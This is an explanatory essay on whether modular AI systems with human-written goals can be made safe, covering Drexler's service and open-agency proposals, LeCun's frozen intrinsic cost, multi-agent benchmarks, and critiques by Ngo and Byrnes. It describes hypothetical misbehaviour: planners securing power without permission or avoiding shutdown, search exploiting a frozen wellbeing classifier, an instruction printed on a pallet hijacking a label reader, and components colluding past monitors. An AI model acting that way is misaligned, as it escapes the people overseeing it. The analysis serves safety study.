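# Modular AI Systems with Human-Defined Goals as an Approach to Safety

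## What a modular, human-directed AI system is, and why it might be safe

A modular AI system consists of separate parts, each with its own job, in a structure that its designers fix beforehand. It is human-directed if people also write the goals those parts serve. Engineers have built robots this way for decades. Several AI researchers now propose the same approach for far more capable systems because people could inspect and limit each part separately, which is hard to do with one large trained network.

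A *component* is a part of an AI system with its own inputs, outputs and assigned job, called its *role*. A *narrow component* can do only one bounded kind of task, such as reading the label on a pallet. A component may be able to do more than its role requires. For example, a general-purpose language model assigned to read labels can still write software. Some components follow rules that programmers wrote, while *learned components* get their behaviour from training on data. An *interface* is the channel and format in which one component passes information to another.

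### One pass through the loop

Suppose a warehouse operator tells a robot to move pallets to a loading bay without striking anyone. The robot's cameras, laser scanner and wheel sensors produce raw readings many times a second. A perception component takes in these readings and outputs an estimate of the warehouse's current state, which consists of the position and speed of the robot and of each pallet and person in view.

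Information is lost at this first interface. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that the object detector in a self-driving car typically outputs only a box around each object and a class label. If the warehouse robot's detector outputs only a box marked "person", no later component can detect that the person is walking backwards while looking at a phone.

The state estimate goes to the *world model*, the component that predicts what will follow from an action. It takes the state and a candidate action, such as driving forward one metre, and returns the state that should result. Often more than one state could result, so the world model has to cover several plausible futures. A worker behind a rack, for example, may stay there or step into the aisle. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), which presents a design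 by Meta's then chief AI scientist, gives the similar example of a driver who slows at a junction because another car might not stop.

The *planner* searches for actions that score well. It assembles a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting states, and passes those states to an *evaluator*, a component that scores or vetoes another component's output. The evaluator applies a *cost function*, which assigns a number to a state of the world. If s₁, s₂, … sₙ are the predicted states over the next n seconds and c is the cost function, the planner looks for the actions that give the smallest total c(s₁) + c(s₂) + … + c(sₙ). The motors carry out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then the sensors take new readings and the process repeats. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. According to Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable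 Energy-Based Models*, the main difference in LeCun's version is that the world model is learned.

The robot's behaviour depends heavily on the cost function. Suppose the function adds 1 point for every second a pallet is still outside the bay, and 1,000 points for every second the moving robot is within a metre and a half of a person. The short route takes 40 seconds and a detour takes 55. If the world model predicts that a worker will stand beside the short route for one second of the trip, that route totals 1,040 points and the robot takes the detour. If the world model predicts only a 1 in 100 chance of this, the expected cost of the short route is 40 + 10 = 50, and the robot takes the short route. The operator asked for no collisions, but under this cost function, saving 15 seconds justifies a 1% chance of a close pass.

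An operator who wants a limit on risk, rather than just a penalty in the score, also needs the evaluator to veto any plan whose predicted risk exceeds some bound, however good its score. Neither the score nor the veto helps if the perception component misses the worker. The short route then scores 40, and every later component works correctly from false information.

### One network instead of many components

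The main alternative is a single neural network that takes in camera images and puts out motor commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. Its network had 29 units in its middle layer and turned a coarse road image and laser range readings into a steering direction. No part of the network was designed to hold a list of nearby objects or a plan.

*End-to-end training* means training all components together on the final result, so that each adapts to the others. The camera-to-motor network is the extreme case, with no designed interfaces inside it. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) measured the benefit of this training on a robot that learned to place a coat hanger on a rack and fit a block into a shape-sorting cube, among other tasks. In the modular version, the vision layers were first trained to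 output the target's position, and the control layers were then trained to use that output. With the target in positions used in training, this version succeeded in 55.6% of trials with the coat hanger and none with the block. After end-to-end training, the success rates were 100% and 96.3%.

The position reports were off by about a centimetre, and many of the tasks allowed only a few millimetres. In a third version, the control layers read the vision layers' internal features instead of the position reports, still without joint training, and success with the cube rose from zero to 70.4%. Much of the loss in performance therefore came from giving the control layers only a position report, and joint training recovered most of the rest. The network was tiny by present standards and the trials were few (27 for the cube), so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The change in the vision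 layers may matter more for safety. After end-to-end training, they picked out different points in the image from the ones they had used to locate the target, as their function shifted towards whatever helped the arm.

End-to-end systems gain performance but are harder to interpret. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits end-to-end driving systems with avoiding compounded errors and information loss, but lists debugging, verification and safety guarantees among the things that suffer when people can no longer interpret the system. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the problem to the lack of intermediate outputs. If the warehouse robot hits someone, the engineers of a modular system can replay the log to see whether the perception component reported the person, whether the world model predicted the step into the aisle, and what score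 the evaluator gave the plan. The engineers of the single network have only an image, a motor command and the many numerical weights in between.

Many designs fall between the two. In LeCun's, all the components are differentiable, so engineers can calculate how a small change in any of them would alter the final cost and use the result to adjust components earlier in the chain. His diagram shows separate boxes, but a developer could train much of the system together, so a diagram alone does not show how separate the components will be after training.

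### Five claims behind the safety case

The argument that such a system would be safe depends on five claims. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and researchers can test each one.

1. *Narrow components cannot pursue broad aims.* A label reader cannot plan, so it cannot plan to mislead the warehouse manager. K. Eric Drexler, a long-standing advocate of this approach, stretches the claim from narrow abilities to narrow tasks. Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, argues that a bounded assignment gives a system no reason to gather resources or protect itself, as an open-ended goal might. The claim about abilities is fairly easy to test: feed a component inputs from far outside its role and see what else it can do. The claim about tasks is harder to test, and it is the one that counts when the components are general models.

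2. *People write the goals, and training cannot change them.* LeCun's design includes a hard-wired cost that training leaves alone. Beside it sits a trainable component, the critic, which predicts what the hard-wired cost will be later on. A rule can thus stay fixed while the predictions that connect it to action change. The test is whether behaviour still follows the written rule after training has altered everything around it.

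3. *Another component checks every output, and the checks end in human goals and sensor data.* Without the second half, each evaluator would need a further evaluator behind it, and so on without end. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, works through an imaginary fleet of electric vehicles. An overheating alert comes in, and a planner suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. A verifier compares the suggestion with known failure modes. A gateway checks the format of each proposed command and runs a simulation first. Only then may a supervisor authorise a cut in power, which operators can reverse, and any failed check halts the process and calls a human. To test a real system of this sort, engineers could plant errors, including false sensor readings, and count how many get through to the motors.

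4. *The components do the jobs their labels name, and people can read what passes between them.* The drifting vision layers in the experiment by Levine and colleagues are an early reason for doubt where training is joint. In the warehouse, an engineer could edit the state estimate by hand, moving a person two metres to the left, and watch whether the robot changes course to match. If it does not, information about people is reaching the planner by some other path, or the planner is ignoring it.

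5. *Checked components add up to a safe system.* Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes a way for this to fail that early robot builders knew well: planning takes time, and the world can change before the plan is ready. The perception component may have been right about the worker, and the evaluator right to approve the plan, and two seconds later the worker is in the aisle. Testing components one at a time would not reveal the fault. Drexler claims more than this fifth point requires. On his view trust can come from structure even where single components are unreliable, because competing planners, critics and monitors catch one another's faults and have opposed roles that make collusion unlikely.

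### Where the design comes from

In the mid-1980s, by Gat's account, most AI researchers divided robot control into sensing, planning and execution, with information flowing one way. Plans became outdated, and researchers sometimes had to chase a robot to press its emergency stop. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed stacking complete layers of behaviour. The lowest layer avoided contact with objects; engineers debugged it thoroughly and then never altered it. Later layers added wandering, exploring and map-making. Higher layers could suppress the signals of lower ones, so the simplest and best-tested layer could be overridden and did not guarantee safety. Gat also reports a complaint that the layers interfered with each other's internal workings, which kept engineers from designing them independently. Around 1990, at least three groups independently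 developed systems with a fast reactive controller, a slow planner and a sequencer to connect them. Work on backup controllers gave the simple component more control over the system. Crenshaw (2008) describes a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, whose architecture switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to preserve the safety of the latter.

The argument about advanced AI came later. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) held that very capable AI could take the form of many services doing bounded tasks under human direction, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. LeCun's 2022 proposal addressed a different problem, how machines might learn and plan as efficiently as animals do. It combined a world model, a planner and a partly hard-wired cost module. From 2023, developers built agents around language models. Nowaczyk describes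 ReAct, a 2023 method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and calls to outside tools, and argues that such agents still depend on the control structures of classical robotics. A generative model often does the planning in these agents, while ordinary software checks the format of its commands and limits which tools it may use.

Drexler now sees practice moving toward his approach. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), he writes, "Compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant." His support for this claim is thin: a February 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that leading results increasingly came from such systems. Google DeepMind's robots are better evidence. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes one model that plans a task and tracks its progress, and another that turns images and language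 into motor control. In November the company released a newer model for turning vision and language into action, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable.

These robots are modular, but their components are not narrow. The planning model also talks with people, coordinates several robots, and safely stops the robot when someone comes too close. The motor-control model is a learned network that turns camera input into motor commands. Modular designs were supposed to replace this kind of network, but here it is one component of a larger system.

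## Narrow components, and general models in narrow roles

The first claim in the safety case is that narrow components cannot pursue broad aims. This is easy to accept for a component that can only read labels, but developers now fill many roles with models that can do far more than the role requires, as Google DeepMind does in its robots. Drexler has defended the modular approach before and after this shift, and the kind of narrowness he relies on has changed.

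### Services with bounded jobs

Drexler called his 2019 proposal Comprehensive AI Services. A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program, and developers optimise it to deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the service has translated the document. Gathering more computers or resisting a shutdown would not improve that translation. Drexler does not object to the translator knowing a great deal, since knowledge of psychology, history or chemical engineering would improve its work. A system that developers optimise for both quality and efficiency would still spend its computation on translating.

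The services have general ability as a collection, so no single service has to be able to do everything. If a client needs a service that does not yet exist, other services design it, build it, try to make it fail in tests, and release it. Drexler also separates learning from use, which people tend to treat as one process because humans learn while they work. A developer can train a system on records from thousands of machines, freeze it, and test it before release, so that the label reader used in the warehouse is the same one engineers tested.

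Drexler expected the insides of learned components to stay unreadable, so he placed his controls at the boundaries between them. A component cannot output information that it never received, in training or in use, however strange its internal coding. An operator can also watch which services a job calls on. A system that organises food supplies will use services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service that synthesises nerve poisons should set off an alarm. Competition on cost should also strip out abilities that a component does not use, so that a vision system, he argued, will reliably lack the ability to prove theorems.

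That last prediction now looks wrong. A single general model in 2026 can both read a label in a photograph and prove a theorem. Drexler assumed that unused abilities cost money, but sharing one general model across many tasks has reduced training costs. Suppose that training a narrow model costs T for each task, training one general model costs G, and adapting the general model to a task costs a. For n tasks, separate training costs nT and sharing costs G + na, so the general model is cheaper once n(T − a) exceeds G. If G is 100T and a is T/100, the general model is cheaper from the 102nd task on. Small models are still cheaper to run for jobs that repeat millions of times. But many services now rely on a few general models, and a fault in one of those models can appear in every service built on it.

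Drexler accepted much of this in 2023. He wrote that he had expected specialised systems, but that language models had shown that one technology could provide very different services. He conceded that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his earlier argument that a single general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents were closer than he had supposed and that people would probably build them. He kept the idea of focused roles, and argued that general models make them easier to create because a new role may need only a new prompt.

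### Roles that any capable model can fill

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) sets out the redesigned proposal, which is for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug.

1. People give a goal, with constraints such as a budget, to several generative models as a prompt. The models return many different plans.
2. Separate critics compare the plans. Most plans go no further, and a badly explained one is a good candidate for rejection.
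3. People choose a plan with the critics' help.
4. Task agents, which are systems that carry out actions, execute the plan in small increments. Each has a schedule, a budget and an obligation to account for what it did.
5. Independent monitors evaluate the results, and people revise the plan.

Drexler does not recommend this structure for quick, narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game, where he considers a single agent efficient and unproblematic. In the warehouse example, the structure would govern the decision to rebuild the loading bay, but the robot would control its own movement over the next metre.

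Drexler clarifies that the structure describes roles and relationships, not the systems that fill them. In his words, "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and large models of any capability could fill any or all of the roles. One general model could propose the factory plan, criticise it in a second session and execute part of it in a third. This changes the safety argument considerably, because in 2019 a component was supposed to lack abilities far from its task. If a component may have all those abilities, safety depends on what the structure lets it see, remember and act on.

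Take a general model in the role of label reader:

| Property | Can the role limit it? | What this means for the label reader |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | It receives one photograph and no floor plan |
| Memory | Yes | Each label starts a fresh session, with no notes from earlier ones |
| Tools | Yes | It returns a line of text and cannot send commands to the motors |
| Duration | Yes | The session ends after one answer |
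| Knowledge | No | It still has whatever it learned in training about warehouses, software and people |
| General skill | No | It can still plan, write a program or compose a persuasive message |

The first four limits are useful, and ordinary software can enforce them. But Drexler's rule about absent information also covers training, and general models train on a large share of what people have written. General skill also creates a weakness that narrow components lack. If someone prints an instruction on a pallet to report a different destination, a general model may obey it, while a simple character recogniser only copies the text.

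The limits are also loosest in the most powerful roles. A component that reads labels needs only one photograph, but one that plans a factory needs broad information, a long working memory and enough time to revise. A commenter on Drexler's essay objected that the arrangement puts strong pressure on its members to win larger budgets, even if each is mostly well behaved. If one model fills both the proposing and the criticising roles, it may also make the same errors in both, even without collusion.

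### Too weak, or general after all

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the 2019 proposal with Drexler several times and remained unconvinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) objects that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

His example of a task that is hard to divide is writing the essay itself. He had to keep a general impression of Drexler's thinking in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. He could not see how one service could do the understanding and pass it to another that did the writing. He accepts that a learned system may well divide itself into parts. But he expects competition to eliminate the requirement that people specify, or even understand, what each part does and how it communicates, because learned representations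 were already outperforming designed ones. The robot with the coat hanger is a small example, since its control layers did much worse when they received only a position report that engineers had defined.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, has argued more sharply that either the divided system is too weak to matter, or one part contains a general intelligence and the division merely hides it. Ngo reaches a similar conclusion by considering what would assign the work. An overseer that combined hundreds of services to solve an unfamiliar problem would need broad knowledge of the world and very strong planning. It would probably also need long, open-ended sessions to carry out a complex plan. Those properties are what made people worry about general agents. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too,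 but that again raises the question of whether the split version can compete.

Another approach is to accept that one component will be powerful and put safeguards around it. David Dalrymple (davidad) takes this approach in his Open Agency Architecture, which relies on formally verifying what that component produces. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler relies instead on separating roles and having people continue to direct the work.

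Ngo expects strong pressure to remove people from that position. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the executive only adds delay. The company might then merge its narrow systems into one and give it an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats. The writer Gwern Branwen has made a similar argument about AI tools in general. An agent can act without waiting for a person to follow its advice, and it can also choose what to look up or practise next, so both users and developers have reasons to turn tools into agents.

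Drexler replies that the pressure to hand over control depends on the kind of decision. In markets and on battlefields, reacting faster can be worth the risk. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people can evaluate advice before acting on it, so they have little incentive to give those decisions up. This is plausible for a board deciding whether to build a factory, but much less so for the thousands of mid-level decisions, such as which supplier to write to or which change to a program to accept. These aren't strategic, and checking one can take longer than making it. Drexler also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding or monitoring it. People could stop taking part while still guiding and monitoring, but they would then depend heavily on whatever does the monitoring.

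### What splitting a task costs and gains

Part of this dispute can be tested. If small parts cannot compete, a system of several components should perform worse than a single agent that uses the same model.

AndroidWorld is a set of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, including calendars, contacts and expense trackers. People succeed at them about 80% of the time. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Minitap with five language-model components. One breaks the goal into steps, one tracks the steps, one captures the state of the screen, one decides what to do next, and one turns the decision into taps and typing. Ordinary code then performs these actions in order and stops if one fails. The final system ran every task three times and solved each at least once, which is what the 100% in the paper's subtitle refers to.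 It succeeded in 98.0% of runs and solved 94.0% of the tasks all three times.

To measure how much the division contributed, the team tested an earlier version of the system on 90 of the tasks, running each task twice. The full version succeeded 79.4% of the time. When one component did all the jobs, with nearly all the other mechanisms still in place, success fell to 53.3%. On a second benchmark of short tasks with simple web forms and buttons, the undivided version succeeded more often, at 78.2% against 70.2%. That gap could be due to chance, but the undivided version was also cheaper, at $0.38 per task against $0.63.

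The gain on long tasks is clearer than the reason for it. Favreau and colleagues divided the work so that each component had a short, clean record to work from, because they thought a single model loses track of the task when plans and action logs pile up in one conversation. But when they sorted 105 failures of a stripped-down single agent by cause, only 12 came from how it managed its record, and none came from mixing plans with logs. Errors in reading the screen or locating things on it caused 31, and repeating the same failed action caused 20.

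In another experiment relevant to Soares's dilemma, the team used a small, cheap model in every role except the deciding one, which kept a leading Google model. Success stayed at 79.4%, but it fell to 10.0% when cheap models filled the deciding role too. Most of the roles therefore need little ability, which fits Drexler's 2019 picture. But the system works only because one component is strong and general, which fits Soares's argument, although the team does not hide this. The cheap model is itself a weaker general model that handles both images and text, rather than a narrow one. Using it outside the deciding role cut the cost per task only from $1.26 to $1.12, so developers have little financial reason to make the switch.

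Phone tasks may suit this design better than most tasks do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a much broader range, with 260 combinations of models, arrangements and benchmarks. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: helpers that work independently, helpers under a coordinator, helpers that debate, and a mixture of the last two. Tools and prompts were the same throughout, and the teams got no more total computation than the single agent.

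Teams did better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. On financial analysis, the coordinated team scored 0.631 and the single agent 0.349, a gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, which scored 0.568. The coordinated team scored 0.282, and the independent helpers scored 0.170, 70% below the single agent. On repairs to real software, all four kinds of team scored between 2% and 15% lower than the single agent.

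The reason is visible in the logs. A question about a merger is easy to divide because one component can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Making a stone wall in the game takes a single agent three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. The coordinated team gave the recipe to one component and the inventory to another, though both were directly available to every component, and only the third component did anything necessary. The team spent computation on messages that the single agent spent on the task.

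Teams with a coordinator contained errors better than teams of independent helpers. Kim and colleagues estimated that mistakes multiplied the extra work by 17.2 when nobody checked the helpers and by 4.4 under a coordinator. The effect on outcomes was smaller, with teams failing tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

The same study offers a rule of thumb that extra components are no longer worth adding once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. Its models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since passed that mark on many benchmarks, so the rule would now favour single agents in most cases. But the rule is not solid. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) points out that the statistical effect behind it is not significant under a stricter correction that Kim and colleagues themselves applied.

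They then tested the rule on customer service, where a simulated customer supplies information bit by bit and the agent has to follow a written policy. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second component that alone could read and change the database, and a third that advised on policy. This is quite close to what an advocate of modular safety would propose, since the component that talks to the customer cannot change the database itself. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations with six fairly small models, the team scored 28 points lower on average than a single agent with a comparable budget for generated text. When the researchers removed the budget, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as much text to do so. The team did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which a separate adviser might be expected to catch, and it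 more often ran out of budget or did nothing.

The design of that team was partly to blame. The orchestrator never saw descriptions of the database component's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the experiment with it, so the 28 points reflect both the faulty interface and the division of labour. A safety designer might well make the same mistake, because hiding tool descriptions from the component that talks to outsiders looks like a sensible precaution.

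Information theory gives a general reason to expect some information loss at an interface between components. Suppose one component reads a task X and passes on a message Y, and a second component uses only Y to produce an answer Z. By the data processing inequality, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the answer can contain no more information about the task than the message did. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this to argue that a single agent is more efficient for a fixed amount of reasoning, provided it makes perfect use of its context. They found that single agents matched or beat multi-agent systems on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same reasoning budget.

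The condition about perfect use matters because real models do not meet it. Over a long task, a model may lose track of what it read earlier, and a short message from another component can then be more useful than a long record. This may be what happened on the phones. But having many parts does not guarantee that a system is divided well. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested teams that software had designed. The teams consistently did worse than a simple method that samples several lines of reasoning from one model and takes the most common answer, and they cost up to ten times as much.

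### How agent products of late 2026 are built

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents with a lead model that can start helpers, give each one part of a job and assemble the results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested this arrangement by having agents build 50 web applications from written specifications. The lead could run up to five helpers at a time, and helpers could not start other helpers. With OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol at medium effort, the team scored 84.9% and the single agent 77.6%. None of the other three comparisons showed a significant difference. Teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents. At maximum effort, an Anthropic Opus 5.5 team cost an average of $122 per application, compared with about $24 for the single agent. Vals AI ran each setup only once.

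These products have components, but the lead model decides at run time how to divide the work, whereas the modular design called for designers to fix the structure beforehand. The scores do not show this difference. GPT 6 Sol split the application among parallel helpers within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus usually began by writing a shared agreement on how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in turn. In that case, a general model defined the interfaces, and only for one job. People still set the number of helpers, the tools and the sandbox, but the model largely decides the roles, which Drexler wanted people to define.

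Some of the fixed structure is disappearing as well. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises business customers to consider folding routers, planners and specialist helpers back into one main loop. In the company's comparisons across several deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions when needed often gave better results than a set of specialists, and often at lower cost. The company also reports often seeing elaborate proposed designs, with frequent feedback that most of their structure did work the model no longer needed help with. Anthropic sells the general model, so it has an interest in this advice, but independent results point in a similar direction. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found that parallel helpers raised scores on randomly chosen programming tasks by only 1 to 5 points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger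 on hard tasks, but with one OpenAI model, a single agent achieved most of it when given one extra sentence telling it to examine a working reference program first. With a newer model the advantage shrank, because single agents had begun to check more of their own work.

This is awkward for safety designers, because a model that checks its own work may score as well as a team with a separate checker but leaves no independent component to catch a bad plan before it is carried out. Anthropic still recommends separate helpers for verification, for parallel work and for giving different parts of a system different permissions. Verification and permissions matter most for control. As single agents improve, developers will have less reason to use separate helpers for performance alone, and those who want an independent check will have to include one as a safety measure.

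## Goals that people write and training cannot change

An independent check needs a standard, which in a human-directed system is a goal that people have written. The second claim in the safety case is that training does not change this goal, however much it changes the components around it. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, gives the most detailed design that depends on this claim. The parts relevant to safety take up a few paragraphs.

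### Six components, one of them partly frozen

| LeCun's name | Job | What learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other components for the task at hand | How it divides a task into subgoals, by a method LeCun leaves open |
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the sensors | How it represents that state |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states | Its predictions |
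| Cost | Gives each state a number, which LeCun calls energy | The critic, but not the intrinsic cost |
| Actor | Searches for actions that lead to low-cost states | Its fast reactions |
| Short-term memory | Stores states together with their costs | Its contents, which supply the critic's training examples |

The actor is the planner under another name. Starting from the current state s[0], it has to

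choose a[0], …, a[T−1] to minimise C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

Pred is the world model and C is the cost. Because the components are differentiable, the actor can calculate how a slightly sharper turn would change the total cost, adjust the turn, and repeat until the total stops falling. This works badly where the cost jumps, for instance when a pallet either fits through a gap or does not, and LeCun suggests other search methods for such cases.

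The cost is the sum of two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). The *intrinsic cost*, IC, is hard-wired. For a robot, LeCun would have this cost rise with excessive force, dangerous heat or a low battery, and fall when a legged robot stands up. He wants the intrinsic cost frozen to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

The *critic*, TC, predicts later values of the intrinsic cost so that the planner doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. It learns from the memory. Suppose the warehouse robot enters a narrow aisle at time τ, and δ seconds later a worker steps close to it and the intrinsic cost jumps to 1,000. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (IC(s at τ+δ) − TC(s at τ))², so the critic learns to predict a high cost when the robot enters that aisle. If the memory holds only night shifts, when the aisles are empty, the critic will predict a low cost for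 the same aisle. The memory may also hold simulated states from the world model, in which case the world model's mistakes become part of the critic's training data.

LeCun argues for steering a machine this way partly on practical grounds. A behaviour that engineers program directly can fail when conditions change, while a planner with an objective can look for another way to meet it. Writing an objective also takes less work than writing out everything the machine should do.

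In later talks, LeCun has called the design objective-driven AI and distinguished two kinds of goal. A *task objective* measures how far a state is from what the user asked for. *Guardrail objectives* are fixed terms that penalize dangerous states whatever the task. In the warehouse, the points for late pallets are the task objective and the 1,000 points for driving close to a person are a guardrail. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's behaviour but does not require the model to check an action against a written rule before acting. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, reports that he expects objective-driven systems to be safe by construction, and compares the task to making aeroplanes safe through engineering and regulation.

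### Acting without the cost

The formula describes only Mode-2, one of the design's two ways of acting. LeCun calls Mode-2 onerous because it occupies the whole system. The single world model can serve only one complex task at a time. For everything else, the system uses Mode-1, in which a *policy* (a network inside the actor) turns the state estimate directly into an action.

Engineers can produce a policy by running the planner, recording the actions it selects, and training the network to give the same actions in the same states. The robot can then use this skill quickly and alongside other skills.

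This weakens the second claim more than LeCun acknowledges. When the policy acts, it chooses the action without using the world model or the cost. The cost component still scores the current state, but the score is only recorded. The policy learned to copy plans shaped by the frozen rule, and whether it follows that rule in a new situation depends on how well the network generalises. A policy trained to copy night-shift plans could drive too fast past a worker even though the written penalty for doing so is intact.

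Engineers could close this gap by running the world model and the cost on each proposed reaction before it reaches the motors. One such check takes much less computation than a full search, but it uses up some of the time the policy is meant to save.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes works full time on the safety of AI systems with this kind of structure. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but argues in four steps that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost, the one component that training cannot change.

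1. *Ordinary drives give reasons to seek control.* LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost include hunger, pain and curiosity. Suppose a low battery adds to the cost, and the world model predicts that people might decide not to recharge the machine. Plans that secure a power supply without anyone's permission then score better than plans that depend on people's goodwill. The same goes for plans that prevent damage, or that guarantee a supply of new things to explore. Deleting these three drives would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the system to learn at all, and an assigned goal such as designing a better solar cell also goes more smoothly for a machine that nobody can interrupt.

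2. *A term for human wellbeing needs a trained classifier.* LeCun suggests counterweights, such as a lower cost when people nearby are joyful. An engineer can write a formula for battery charge, but not for joy. Byrnes guesses at how one might do it. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether someone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

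3. *The planner searches for the classifier's mistakes.* The network is reliable, at best, on scenes like the ones people rated. The planner compares a vast range of possible futures and picks those with the lowest cost, including any that the network wrongly scores as wonderful. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking the machine. They are in company, apparently joyful, full of praise and free of pain, so the network might give the scene nearly perfect marks. In a milder example, the machine edits films of happy people and finds that certain odd textures push the score higher still.

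4. *The critic generalises a second time.* It learned from intrinsic costs in the past, and has to estimate them for plans that may be unlike anything in the past. Here too the search favours plans whose cost the critic underestimates. Someone who corrects one such mistake has no assurance about the others.

The second step matters most for the claim that people write the goals, because people wrote only the ratings, and a training process turned those into the goal. The frozen network still satisfies LeCun's rule, since no later training changes it, but freezing it also preserves its errors.

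The first step applies only to a machine far more capable than the warehouse robot. A robot that can only drive and lift has no way to secure its own electricity, however large the penalty for a flat battery. The argument does apply to the systems LeCun eventually wants, which could predict and influence people's decisions. But Byrnes bases it on the system's design, without experiments, and he had to fill in much of that design himself because LeCun's text describes the social drives in only a few phrases.

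LeCun had already answered a version of the first step in an online debate with Bengio and others, which Parlons Futur reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that a robot sent for coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot fetch coffee when switched off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee. He added that it would be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms.

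The first reply, like Drexler's argument about bounded tasks, works for tasks that end, such as errands. It does not cover the intrinsic cost in LeCun's own paper, because the system's ultimate goal there is to keep that cost low over the long run, and needs such as charging a battery keep recurring. The second reply assumes that engineers can write the safeguard terms, which Byrnes doubts.

### A frozen cost that reads a changing world model

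A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that he had misunderstood the design, because the intrinsic cost receives the internal variables that perception and the world model use to represent the state of the world, not raw video. LeCun's text supports this reading. It helps the design somewhat, because a trick with the texture of a film is less likely to fool a component that receives "a film is playing" than one that receives the pixels.

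Byrnes conceded that the classifier's errors might become less severe, but he saw no reason for them to disappear, and the critic would still have to generalise as well. He also thought labelling would get harder, because people cannot judge a list of numbers that reflects how the machine represents a scene as easily as they can judge a video frame. If someone is physically comfortable but mentally distressed, the right label may depend on which of these facts the numbers represent.

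His last point is the hardest to reconcile with the second claim. The world model keeps learning, so its internal variables can change their meaning, while the cost calculated from them stays frozen. Suppose the seventh number in the warehouse robot's state estimate is the distance to the nearest person, and the intrinsic cost adds 1,000 points when that number falls below 1.5. After another month of training, the network may represent distance with other numbers and use the seventh for the grip of the floor. The frozen rule would then penalise slippery floors and no longer penalise getting too close to people.

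Another commenter proposed treating "frozen" as a matter of degree. Developers could let the world model learn slowly enough for people and checking tools to keep up with it, or keep it fixed for the life of a released version. They could also train separate networks to translate its states into readable text. Fixing the world model within a version removes the problem for that version, but it also removes much of what LeCun wants from the design, in which the robot can correct its world model after each step by comparing its prediction with what it then observed. Engineers could instead adjust the cost after each update to match the new world model, but then training has changed the cost.

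Engineers can protect some guardrails more simply by fixing the interface so that the cost function reads a sensor measurement, such as a distance in metres from a laser scanner, instead of a learned variable. The meaning of that measurement does not drift. This works for rules about distance, speed, force or temperature, which cover much of what a warehouse operator cares about, but not for rules about wellbeing, deception or consent, which no sensor measures. LeCun's fixed cost is therefore more credible for the physical hazards that industrial safety engineers already handle than for the social behaviour he hopes it will produce in more capable machines.

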